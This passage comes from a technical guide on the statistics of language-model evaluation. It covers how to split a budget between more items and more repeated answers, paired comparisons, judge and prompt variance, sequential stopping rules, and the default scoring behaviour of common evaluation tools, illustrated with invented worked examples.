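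If each answer costs nine units from A and one unit from B, and the two models have equal answer noise, B should give three times as many answers as A. Six answers from each model would cost 60 units per item. Five from A and 15 from B would cost the same but reduce the answer noise of the difference between their scores by 20%.

With items that cost c_p, the best number for each model is

K_A\* = √(σ_A²c_p/(ω²c_A)) and K_B\* = √(σ_B²c_p/(ω²c_B)).

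The rule that K = 1 is best when items are free can fail when the models' prices differ, because its proof assumed the same K for both models. If model A answers each item once, the price of that answer is a fixed cost of adding an item, so it can be worth sampling the cheaper model B more than once per item. In the invented example where A is nine times as expensive, taking one answer per item from A and three from B gives a variance 14% lower than taking one from each, for the same total cost.

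The extreme case is a baseline model that someone has already run many times. Its stored answers require no new sampling, so the evaluator should use all of them and spend the whole budget on the new model. The answer noise of the difference then approaches σ_A²/K_A, about half of what it would be with K_A answers from each model.

### Shared random numbers lower the best K

Common random numbers lower the answer noise of the difference by 2γ, twice the covariance between the two models' scores on an item. The best number of answers becomes

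K\* = √((σ_A² + σ_B² − 2γ)c_p/(2ω²c_g)).

For two models with equal answer noise, a correlation of r between their scores within an item multiplies K\* by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, K\* for the invented pair falls from 11.5 to 5.8. The evaluator can then take six answers per item instead of 12 and use the freed budget to add 96 items. In the 37,000-answer example, the standard error falls from 0.93 to 0.78 points.

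Sharing noise between two models works only for matched answers, so it is poorly suited to unequal numbers of samples per item (K). If model A gives five answers to an item and model B gives 15, ten of B's answers have no match. Scoring token probabilities directly removes the need to resample.

### Splitting answers when the benchmark is fixed

For the fixed-benchmark target, only answer noise counts once the evaluator runs every item, so the remaining question is how to divide the answers among the items. With K_i answers to item i and N items, the variance of one model's score is

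**Var(mean score) = (1/N²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)/K_i**

where p_i is the model's chance of success on item i. One more answer to an item reduces its term in the sum by p_i(1 − p_i)/(K_i(K_i + 1)). The best plan gives each new answer to the item with the largest reduction, which makes K_i roughly proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on adaptive sampling, traces it to work on surveys that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.

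Items with pass rates of 50%, 90% and 99% should get answers in a ratio of about 5:3:1. This can be much more precise than an equal split when the model always passes or always fails most items. Suppose it does so on 80 of 100 items and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. Ten answers per item give a standard error of 0.71 percentage points. One answer for each of the 80 items and 46 for each of the other 20 also total 1,000 answers, but reduce the standard error to 0.33 points.

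In practice nobody knows the pass rates beforehand, and estimating them uses part of the budget. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes sampling every item a few times, then dividing the remaining samples in proportion to each item's estimated standard deviation. With 0/1 scores and a short first round, this can badly misallocate the remaining samples. If the first round takes three samples per item, an item that the model solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of three successes. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no further samples. *TS-Neyman* also warns of the opposite error, in which an item gets far too many samples because its early results happened to be mixed.

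Using an item's first answers to decide whether to sample more can also bias the score. Suppose an evaluator takes two answers per item and continues to ten only if the two disagree. For an item that the model solves 90% of the time, the expected average is 95.8%, because sampling usually stops after two correct answers. For an item that it solves 10% of the time, the expected average is too low by the same amount, but on a test with mostly easy items these errors don't cancel.

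Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, deal with both problems. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the same small number of answers from every item.
2. Estimate each item's answer variance with a Bayesian model that pools information across items, so that an item with a perfect pilot still has some estimated variance.
3. Divide the remaining answers by Neyman allocation, with at least one new answer for every item.
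4. Average the pilot and the later answers separately, and combine the two averages with a weight chosen before the evaluation began.

Fixing the weight in advance keeps the score unbiased. Tests of the method covered six Qwen models and 18 groups of problems in mathematics, science and coding, with 1,024 recorded answers to every problem. Compared with equal allocation, the method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with eight answers per item and by 33.6% with 64. An evaluator who knew every pass rate would have reduced it by about 60%. The method's reductions in variance lower the standard error by only 7% and 19%, so the extra effort is worthwhile mainly for large or frequently repeated evaluations.

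The same allocation works for the population target once an evaluator has used all of a benchmark's items, but it reduces only the answer noise, so the variance cannot fall below ω²/n. In a comparison, each model's answers should be allocated across items according to that model's own pass rates, unless the models share random numbers.

### Covering every item and measuring the noise

An evaluator who can collect very few answers on a fixed benchmark has to choose between covering all the items and repeating some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on recorded results from 880 tasks in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with five outputs per task from each of 16 model configurations. The evaluator had to estimate each configuration's average over all 4,400 outputs from 1,100 of them.

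Their design takes one random output from every task and a second from 220 random tasks. It reduced the mean squared error by a median of 87% compared with drawing 1,100 outputs at random from the whole set. A random draw misses some tasks altogether, which reintroduces item noise.

The evaluator uses the 220 repeats to measure the error. With one output per task, the evaluator can't distinguish a model that always gives the same result on a task from one whose results vary, so an interval that is valid for both has to be wide. Repeated outputs that agree justify a narrower interval. Cheng and colleagues' intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random draws, and narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations. When they skipped some tasks to run more repeats, the intervals were about 30% wider than with random draws.

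These intervals are conservative because they make no assumptions about how the outputs arose, and they have an advantage only when outputs to the same task mostly agree. On recorded agent runs with up to two attempts each, the method gave narrower intervals than random draws in only 6 of 144 conditions. An evaluator estimating the population target doesn't need repeated samples to get a valid standard error.

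## When the simple rule for items and resamples fails

The simple rule is to use every available item once before sampling a second answer to any item. It holds when the result is an average of item scores and the only noise comes from the items and answers. It can fail for majority votes and many comparisons with human ratings, which are not such averages. It can also fail when all items share a prompt or judge model, because the shared prompt or judge adds noise too.

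### Metrics that need several answers per item

Some measures of performance can't be computed from one answer per item. An agent that handles the same request every day has to succeed every time, so its evaluators may report the share of items it gets right in all of k tries. If a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, success in any of k tries matters more. Some developers let a model answer several times and take a majority vote, so they need to measure the accuracy of that vote.

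In an invented case modelled on Wang's caveats about averaging, model A has a 60% chance of being right on each question of a true-or-false test. Model B is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 70% |
| Right in all of 5 tries | 8% | 70% |
| Right in any of 5 tries | 99% | 70% |
| Majority vote of 5 | 68% | 70% |
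| Majority vote of 25 | 85% | 70% |

An evaluator who samples one answer per question would see only that B is ahead by about ten points. That conclusion is right for someone who will ask each question once. But when the final answer is chosen by a vote among seven or more answers, A is better, and its score approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

Wang recommends averages for most controlled experiments but warns about changes that mainly make a model more consistent. If training raises the chance of success on every question from 60% to 90%, the average rises by 30 points, but majority voting with the old model could already have scored close to 100%.

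In another of Wang's examples, models A and B have a 60% and 61% chance, respectively, of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers, B's lead in average score becomes statistically significant, though 80% power takes about 375 answers per question from each model. If each model's answers to a question are instead combined by majority vote, both models score 100%.

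A vote also needs a rule for ties, which can affect the result as much as the models do. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* reports an experiment in which a Qwen model judged pairs of answers by a vote of four calls. Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its accuracy by 1.9 points when ties counted as abstentions, but raised it by 8.0 points when a coin flip settled them.

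To estimate success in all or any of k tries, the evaluator needs at least k answers per item. For an item with c right answers out of K, unbiased estimates are

**all k right: C(c, k)/C(K, k)**

**at least one right: 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Raising the observed share of right answers to the power k gives a biased estimate. For an item with a 60% chance of success, the true chance of two successes in two tries is 0.36, but the squared share from five answers averages 0.41. Adding items doesn't reduce this bias.

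Once K reaches k, new items are often the better choice again. For example, when k is 2 and the total number of answers is fixed, collecting three answers per item instead of two raises the variance by 12.5% if difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. But if every item has the same 60% chance, collecting four answers per item instead of two lowers the variance by 17%.

### Flagging single items

Evaluators and developers sometimes want a list of specific items, such as those that are too hard for a model or that it solves unreliably. Estimation errors on different items can't cancel out in such a list, so only sampling more answers to the same item makes the result for that item more precise.

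Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how many answers per problem are needed to make such a list. They used 1,023 mathematics problems and a small Qwen model, and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With eight answers per problem, a problem is listed only if all eight are wrong, because one correct answer is already a 12.5% success rate. A problem the model solves 20% of the time has a 17% chance of being listed by mistake, and one it solves 5% of the time has a 34% chance of being left out.

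The researchers measured agreement between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on either. They fitted a model of how success rates vary across problems and used it to predict this agreement:

| Answers per problem | Predicted agreement between two lists |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

New runs with 40 and 64 answers agreed slightly better than predicted. The last two rows are extrapolations, and all the numbers depend on how many problems lie near the 10% threshold.

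Pooling the answers is also better than combining several verdicts. One decision based on 128 answers gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting the same answers into four blocks of 32, and listing a problem only if it was marked as hard in all four, gave 0.79.

### Comparing responses with human ratings

Some tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, have no single right answer. For these tasks, researchers collect several human ratings per item and check how closely a model's responses match them. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed number of responses between more items and more responses per item. They fitted a simulator to real sets of ratings. In each simulation, model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters and model B from a slightly altered one,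 so A was better by construction.

For two of their metrics, collecting as many as 100 responses per item gave stronger evidence of A's lead than using more items with fewer responses each. One was the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. The other was the earth mover's distance, which compares the full distributions of responses. For another metric, the number of items on which A was closer to the raters than B, using more items worked better.

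The mean absolute error behaves differently from an average score, so this does not contradict the rule for averages. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, single ratings and responses have a standard deviation of 0.2 around each item's mean, and model B's responses are 0.05 too high on every item. The table shows three ways to divide 2,500 responses from each model and 2,500 human ratings.

| Responses per item | Items | A's expected error | B's expected error | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
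|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.0035 | about 0.8 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.017 | about 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.028 | about 4.5 |

With one response per item, even the perfect model A has a large error, because a single response and a single rating usually differ by chance. This noise hides almost all of B's bias. More responses per item reduce the noise before the metric takes the absolute value, so the expected difference between the models grows. With an average score, the expected difference is the same for every K, and resamples only make the estimate more precise.

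An evaluator could also compare the models' average responses. B's average is 0.05 higher than A's, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.04/2,500) = 0.0057 in all three rows, so the number of responses per item makes no difference. If B's bias varied from item to item, the rule would hold and more items would be better.

In the simulations, model B's flaw also didn't depend on the type of item. Real models often fail on particular kinds of items, and a test with 25 items could leave those kinds out. The case for 100 responses per item is therefore weaker in practice than in the simulations.

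Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real raters together with their ratings. They used DICES, in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations for safety, and a toxicity dataset in which each group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. They created model B by copying the raters' responses and changing 30% of them at random. For each metric, the table gives the smallest total number of responses at which B's flaw was statistically significant, and the number of responses per item that worked best at that total.

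| Metric | DICES: total | DICES: per item | Toxicity: total | Toxicity: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Items won | 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The best number of ratings per item therefore depends on the data as well as the metric. For DICES it could be higher than 100, the largest number tried. The toxicity comments had only five ratings each, so the results for 10 and 20 come from reusing those five.

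Keeping track of raters also weakened the evidence, for the same reason that clustering does. On the toxicity data, it raised the total needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

### A best number of repeats in between

For some quantities, both very few and very many repeats per item are wasteful. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* studies one of them, how much a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. The judge has some probability of each verdict under each wording, and prompt dependence is the average squared distance between these probabilities and their mean over all wordings.

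Estimating a square without bias takes a product of two separate estimates. If x is the true value and e and e′ are independent errors, then

(x + e)(x + e′) = x² + x(e + e′) + ee′.

With R repeats, the variance of each error falls as 1/R. The variance of the middle term therefore also falls as 1/R, but that of the last term falls as 1/R². For M items, the variance of the estimate has the form

**(S² + L/R + Q/R²)/M**

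where S² is the variance of the true quantity between items, and L and Q are the sizes of the two kinds of answer noise. If the total number of calls T = MR is fixed, this becomes

(S²R + L + Q/R)/T.

More repeats per item leave fewer items, which raises the first term, but they also lower the last term. The sum is smallest at R\* = √(Q/S²). The paper derives this optimum for a related quantity, the difference in error between two ways of collecting four votes from a judge.

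If S² is 0.01 and Q is 0.16, for example, the best number of repeats is 4, because the two terms that depend on R add up to 0.08 there, compared with 0.17 at 1 or 16 repeats. An average score has no Q term, so the fewest repeats are always best. Success in both of two tries is a product, which is why extra answers helped when all items were equally hard. The pilot estimate of ω² is another such quantity, and 100 items with eight answers each gave a better estimate than 400 items with two.

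Leaving chance agreement uncorrected can also reverse a conclusion. In a test with four calls for each combination of item, wording and answer order, the uncorrected estimates of prompt dependence were 0.025 for a Qwen judge and 0.019 for a Gemma judge. After correction they were 0.005 and 0.018, because most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity to wording was random variation in its answers.

### Noise that more items don't remove

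The items in an evaluation usually share the same instructions, and often the same judge model and few-shot examples (worked examples at the start of the prompt). Like a seed shared across items, each of these choices adds noise that adding more items doesn't average out.

A wording effect that is equal for both models cancels in a paired comparison, leaving the interaction, which is the extent to which a wording favours one model over the other. With V wordings and an interaction variance of τ² for each model, the interaction adds 2τ²/V to the variance of the difference.

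In the previous section's invented example, the difference between the two models has a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,000 items and one answer per item. If τ is 1 point, the correct standard error with a single wording is 2.0 points. Using 10,000 items lowers it only to 1.5. Dividing the original 1,000 items among four wordings lowers it to about 1.6 without any extra model calls. The same method works for few-shot examples, since an evaluator can draw new ones for each item.

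Messing builds these sources into a framework called total evaluation error. In simplified form, the variance of a mean score from n items, V wordings, M judges and K repeats is

**σ_item²/n + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + interactions + σ_w²/(nVMK)**

The variance from each interaction has its own divisor. For example, the variance from the interaction between items and judges is divided by nM, the number of items times the number of judges. A pilot that crosses several wordings and judges lets us estimate each variance, and we can then use the formula to predict the standard error of any other design.

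Ignoring the shared terms does more harm as a test grows. Messing scored matches from Chatbot Arena with one judge and one wording, and compared the results with the average over three judges and five wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but at 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around the score from that one judge and wording.

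Different sources of noise dominated in two of Messing's applications. The first is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded Messing's work. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, judges' disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and their different reactions to prompt wording for 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Prompt wording by itself and repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%.

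Messing then projected the standard error of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. If items had been the only source of noise, nine times as many items would have cut the standard error by 67%, so varying the judges is an expensive way to reduce it. At the original budget, using fewer items to pay for more judges reduced the standard error by only 9%.

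The second application, the multiple-choice test MMLU, has an answer key and no judge. Items accounted for 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls:

- Using one prompt and repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided plan.
- Using one prompt and calling each item once worked well until the items ran out, after which its error stopped falling.
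- The guided plan added items first and then new wordings. At large budgets, its error was about half that of the plan with one call per item.

So when a benchmark has no more items to add, rewording a prompt can be more useful than sampling another answer to the same prompt. The small share attributed to wording also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%.

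For agents, the surrounding software affects scores much as a prompt does. Messing reanalysed results on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, from 17 models and six sets of agent software. The interaction between model and software had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared using only one set of software, one would therefore need to lead by about 9.7 points to support a claim that it is better with such software in general, however many tasks they attempted. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, while Messing's wider intervals separated none.

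Messing's model leaves out the interaction between the judge and the model under test, which is what matters most when comparing models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with 350,000 judgments of several dozen systems by nine judges. Anand's measure of reliability is the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited items, it can't exceed

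σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²),

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from judges favouring particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges with 30 items reached the same reliability of 0.75 as one judge with 77 items. That takes 60 judgments instead of 77. No number of items would have reached 0.80 with one judge.

This ceiling depends on the panel of judges. With one general scoring guide, it was 0.60 on MT-Bench across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. Asking judges to choose between two systems' answers raised it to 0.99, so one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so judges have to see each pair in both orders.

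Making a judge more consistent doesn't solve the problem. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised corrected prompt dependence from 0.011 to 0.054. Adding fixed examples to Qwen's prompt made it less sensitive to wording but more sensitive to which answer came first.

The value of a repeat varies so much that evidence that repeats add little needs careful interpretation. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 responses about 20 brands from three models in eight languages. Spreading queries across languages and models helped far more than repeating them, and repeats beyond the fifth added almost nothing. But this result is a poor basis for a general rule because a sentiment classifier scored 91.9% of the responses as exactly neutral. Żatuchin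 therefore treats the estimated variances as only a first approximation.

A companion paper, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), found that five runs gave a reliability of 0.95 when the comparison covered many combinations of models and questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0 to 0.52) when it covered five prompts to a single model. The best estimate was that the second comparison would need 56 runs, but the data were also consistent with no number of runs being enough.

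### Telling which failure applies

An evaluator can find out whether the simple rule applies with three checks before spending the main budget:

1. Try to compute the result from one answer per item. If that is impossible, as with a majority vote or success in all of five tries, the metric sets a minimum for K.
2. Recompute the pilot result many times from a random half of each item's answers. An average score will stay the same apart from chance. If the result moves consistently in one direction, as the mean absolute error does, K affects the size of the result as well as its precision, so simulate several designs from the pilot data.
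3. List everything that all items share, such as the instructions, few-shot examples, judge and agent software. Change one of them, rerun both models on the same items, and see how far the difference between the models moves. For the invented pair on 500 items, answer noise alone would typically move it by 2.5 points with one answer per item and 1.3 points with four. A much larger shift means that the evaluator should use several versions of that component or limit the claim to the version tested.

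## A worked comparison from pilot to report

This section uses the invented pair of models from the last few sections to show how the steps fit together. Suppose a team has trained a new checkpoint, A, and wants to know whether it solves more mathematics problems than the current checkpoint, B. The team has 400 problems with an answer key and a budget of 4,000 answers per model. It wants to make a claim about problems of this kind in general, so it needs the population target.

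The team first runs a pilot with 100 random problems and eight answers per problem from each model. The estimators described earlier give item noise of σ_b² = 0.15 for each model, answer noise of σ_A² = σ_B² = 0.08, and a difference variance of ω² = 0.03. The estimate of ω² is the least certain, with a standard error of about 0.007. The pilot answers can count towards the 4,000 as long as the team uses them only to estimate variances and doesn't check which model is ahead.

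### From variances to a sample size

The team will call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, δ must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

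In general notation, z_{α/2} is the multiplier for the significance level (1.96 for 5%) and z_β is the one for power (0.84 for 80%). Inserting the paired standard error gives

**δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n]**

and solving for the number of items gives

**n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²**

Miller derives both formulas. With 5% significance and 80% power, the first factor in the second formula is 7.85. The invented pair would need these numbers of items:

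| True difference to detect | One answer per item | Ten answers per item | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 597 | 145 | 95 |
| 3 points | 1,657 | 402 | 262 |
| 2 points | 3,729 | 903 | 589 |
| 1 point | 14,913 | 3,611 | 2,355 |

With 400 problems, the team can aim to detect a difference of 3 points but not 2. A team that especially wants to avoid missing an improvement may want more than 80% power. Kaplan notes that the minimum detectable effect is 1.16 times as large at 90% power as at 80%, and 1.29 times at 95%.

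If the problems come in clusters, Miller replaces each variance in the formulas with a clustered version. For clusters of equal size, this amounts to multiplying the total variance by the design effect. With four problems per source and a correlation of 0.2 between the item-level differences, the design effect is 1.6. The minimum detectable effect for 400 problems with ten answers each then rises from 3.0 to 3.8 points.

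### Five designs compared

The next table applies the first formula to five designs. The last one uses the same data as the third but ignores the pairing.

| Design | Answers per model | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, once each | 400 | 2.18 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 items, 40 times each | 4,000 | 1.84 points | 5.2 points |
| 400 items, 10 times each | 4,000 | 1.07 points | 3.0 points |
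| 4,000 fresh items, once each | 4,000 | 0.69 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 items, 10 times each, analysed unpaired | 4,000 | 2.81 points | 7.9 points |

Taking ten answers per item instead of one cuts the answer noise of the difference from 0.16 to 0.016. The total variance per item falls from 0.19 to 0.046, about a quarter of its original value, so the minimum detectable effect halves.

Collecting 40 answers to each of 100 items removes almost all the answer noise, but it averages the item noise over only a quarter as many items. Even unlimited answers to those 100 items would lower the minimum detectable effect only to 4.9 points.

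The design with 4,000 fresh items is best because every answer also reduces item noise, but it needs 3,600 more items than the team has.

The unpaired analysis keeps all the item noise from both models, so it is less sensitive than a paired analysis that uses one answer per item and a tenth as many answers in total.

The team chooses 400 items with ten answers each. The 95% interval for ω² is about 0.016 to 0.044, which implies a minimum detectable effect of 2.5 to 3.4 points.

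### How many items a new test needs

Miller recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from an example with a true difference of 3 points, no answer noise and ω² = 1/9, where the formula gives 969 questions. The correct variance for that example is 1/12, as explained in the section on paired comparisons, which lowers the result to about 730 questions.

Answer noise raises the number of questions needed again. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the same example, each model has answer noise of 1/6. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 3,630 questions with one answer each, or 1,020 with ten. So 1,000 questions is a reasonable target with about ten answers per question, but too low with one.

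Measured variances are a better guide than this example. Under Wang's p(1 − p) rule, detecting a 3-point difference with one answer per item takes about 2,200 items when the models score 50% and about 800 when they score 90%.

Miller's resampling example has the same error. Miller reports that for 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

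### What to fix before the run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide advises evaluators to specify what they are measuring, and why, before they run anything. It also recommends doing a power analysis and choosing numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against the budget.

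For this comparison, the team should write down:

- the claim, which determines whether item noise counts and what the clusters are;
- the main comparison, the significance level and the smallest difference worth detecting;
- the items, the number of answers per item and the rule for generating seeds;
- the prompt, temperature, answer limit and grading method;
- how to treat answers that time out, crash or break the required format;
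- how many times anyone will look at the results, and what will happen after each look.

The rule for failed answers is easy to overlook. If checkpoint A writes longer answers and 3% of them reach the limit, counting those as wrong instead of dropping them could lower its score by about 2 points, which is most of the difference the team hopes to detect.

Evaluators often have to adjust a prompt or a grading guide after seeing early outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Making these adjustments on problems outside the 400 is safer, because otherwise the team might keep whichever prompt happened to favour A. Kaplan fixed the main comparison and analysis of each experiment in advance and labelled later analyses as exploratory, so readers know which results to trust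 less.

### Stopping early and adding answers

Suppose the team checks the result after every 80 items and stops as soon as the difference is significant. Each check has a 5% chance of a false positive when the models are equally good. Over five checks, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is about 14%.

Adding answers after a disappointing result causes the same problem. If the team takes one answer per item, finds no significant difference, then takes nine more per item and tests again, the false-positive rate is about 9%. Testing at 2.5% both times would keep the total below 5%, but the team would have to decide this before the first test.

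Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) propose group sequential testing, a standard solution from clinical trials, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. The evaluator sets the maximum number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need. They use the version named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, which keeps the threshold the same at every look. For five equally spaced looks, it is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The team's minimum detectable effect would rise from 3.0 to about 3.3 points, but the team would have a good chance of stopping early if the true difference is large. The team should run the items in random order and collect all ten answers to each item before the next look.

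Arviv and colleagues also describe rules for stopping when the difference is too small to matter, when a useful improvement has become unlikely, or when more data would hardly narrow the interval. They tested the approach on 1,000 pairs of vision-language models, using a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. The approach usually saved at least 60% of the examples for pairs more than 2 points apart, but typically needed the whole benchmark for pairs less than 1.2 points apart.

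Their sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but it could use up to twelve times as much data. They acknowledge that a fixed-sample test is more powerful for the same number of examples.

Other methods don't require a fixed number of looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis that two models are equally good. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes part of it on A winning the next item where the models disagree. If the models are equally good, the game is fair, and the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every item and stop when the money reaches $20.

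This freedom reduces power. In the earlier example with 22 disagreements, A won 16, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.033. A bettor who staked the same fraction each time would have finished with only $10.60, even with the best fraction chosen in hindsight.

An evaluator who wants an interval can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct these for one model's score on a fixed benchmark, using earlier models' results to choose the next question. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules, so a random order is a sensible default.

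Betting methods also need independent observations. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether vision-language models understand price charts, therefore bets on the average score of a block of related items. The same approach would suit questions that share a passage.

If one model's lead ends an evaluation early, that lead is likely to be an overestimate whatever the method, because a lucky run of items makes stopping more likely. The report should include the planned maximum number of items and the number at which the evaluation stopped.

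### Running the analysis

For each problem, the team averages the scores of each model's ten answers and subtracts B's average from A's. It then computes the mean and standard error of the 400 differences. In this invented case, A scores 65.4% and B scores 62.5%. The difference is 2.9 points with a standard error of 1.07, so the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.0 and p = 0.007.

The result is significant even though the observed difference of 2.9 points is below the minimum detectable effect of 3.0, because significance only requires a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, or 2.1 points. The interval still includes improvements that may be too small to matter. If the team had required evidence of at least a 2-point improvement before replacing B, this result wouldn't have been enough.

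If the difference had been 0.4 points, the team could have reported how large a difference might remain undetected, which is more informative than "no significant difference". Kaplan does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval. Here that interval would run from −1.4 to 2.2 points, so the bound would be ±2.2 points.

Several free tools do parts of this analysis, but their default settings affect the results. One is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its *Scoring Metrics* documentation, Inspect by default averages repeated answers to each item before computing the score and standard error. If the user turns this averaging off, it computes the standard error as if every answer were a separate observation. For checkpoint A, that would give a standard error of 0.76 points instead of 2.0.

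Inspect can cluster standard errors by any field in the item data. It computes confidence intervals from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The example in its documentation clusters a science test by subject category, which is appropriate only if the claim extends to subjects outside the test.

It also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, which is a poor test for a paired comparison. The intervals for A and B are each about ±3.9 points, so they would stop overlapping only at a gap of 7.8 points, whereas a gap of 2.1 points is enough in the paired analysis. Each built-in metric summarises one model's run, so the team should compute the paired difference from the item scores.

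According to lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*, the tool by default keeps only the score of the first answer to each question when a test has repeats. Unless the team selected "mean" instead, it would generate 4,000 answers per model but have the same 6.1-point sensitivity as with 400.

*evalci* takes a table with one row per item, model and answer, and can read the output of lm-evaluation-harness. It reports the paired difference with an interval and a p-value. But its default power calculation assumes that each model is tested on a separate sample of items. For a 3-point difference at the invented pair's accuracy, it would give a requirement of about 4,000 items with one answer each, while a paired comparison needs 1,657. A simulation option lets the user add a correlation between the models.

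### Checks that expose mistakes

The team can also compare A with itself by splitting its ten answers to each problem into two sets of five and analysing them as if they came from two models. The true difference is zero, and the standard error should be about 0.9 points. A difference of exactly zero suggests that the answers are copies. A difference of 3 points suggests that something changed between the two sets, such as the server or the prompt. Comparing the earliest five answers with the latest five makes such a change easier to detect.

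One self-comparison is a single draw, so it is better to repeat the check for many models or test sets, as Kaplan did. The check covers only answer noise, so it can't validate the choice of clusters.

Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Two samples from one configuration typically differed by that much, so answer noise may explain the variation. Running both checkpoints side by side on the same server takes little extra work and removes any doubt about whether server differences affected the comparison.

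**Compare item-level and pooled errors.** A pooled analysis treats all 4,000 answers per model as independent.

| Quantity | Item-level standard error | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 2.0 points | 0.76 points |
| Paired difference | 1.07 points | 0.69 points |
| Unpaired difference | 2.81 points | 1.07 points |

If the published error matches the pooled column, the evaluator probably counted repeated answers as independent. The two errors being compared should both be paired or both be unpaired, because the mistakes of pooling answers and failing to pair them can cancel. In this example, making both mistakes gives 1.07 points, which is the correct error for the paired difference. This happens because pooling wrongly divides the item noise by ten, and pairing correctly reduces it by the same factor.

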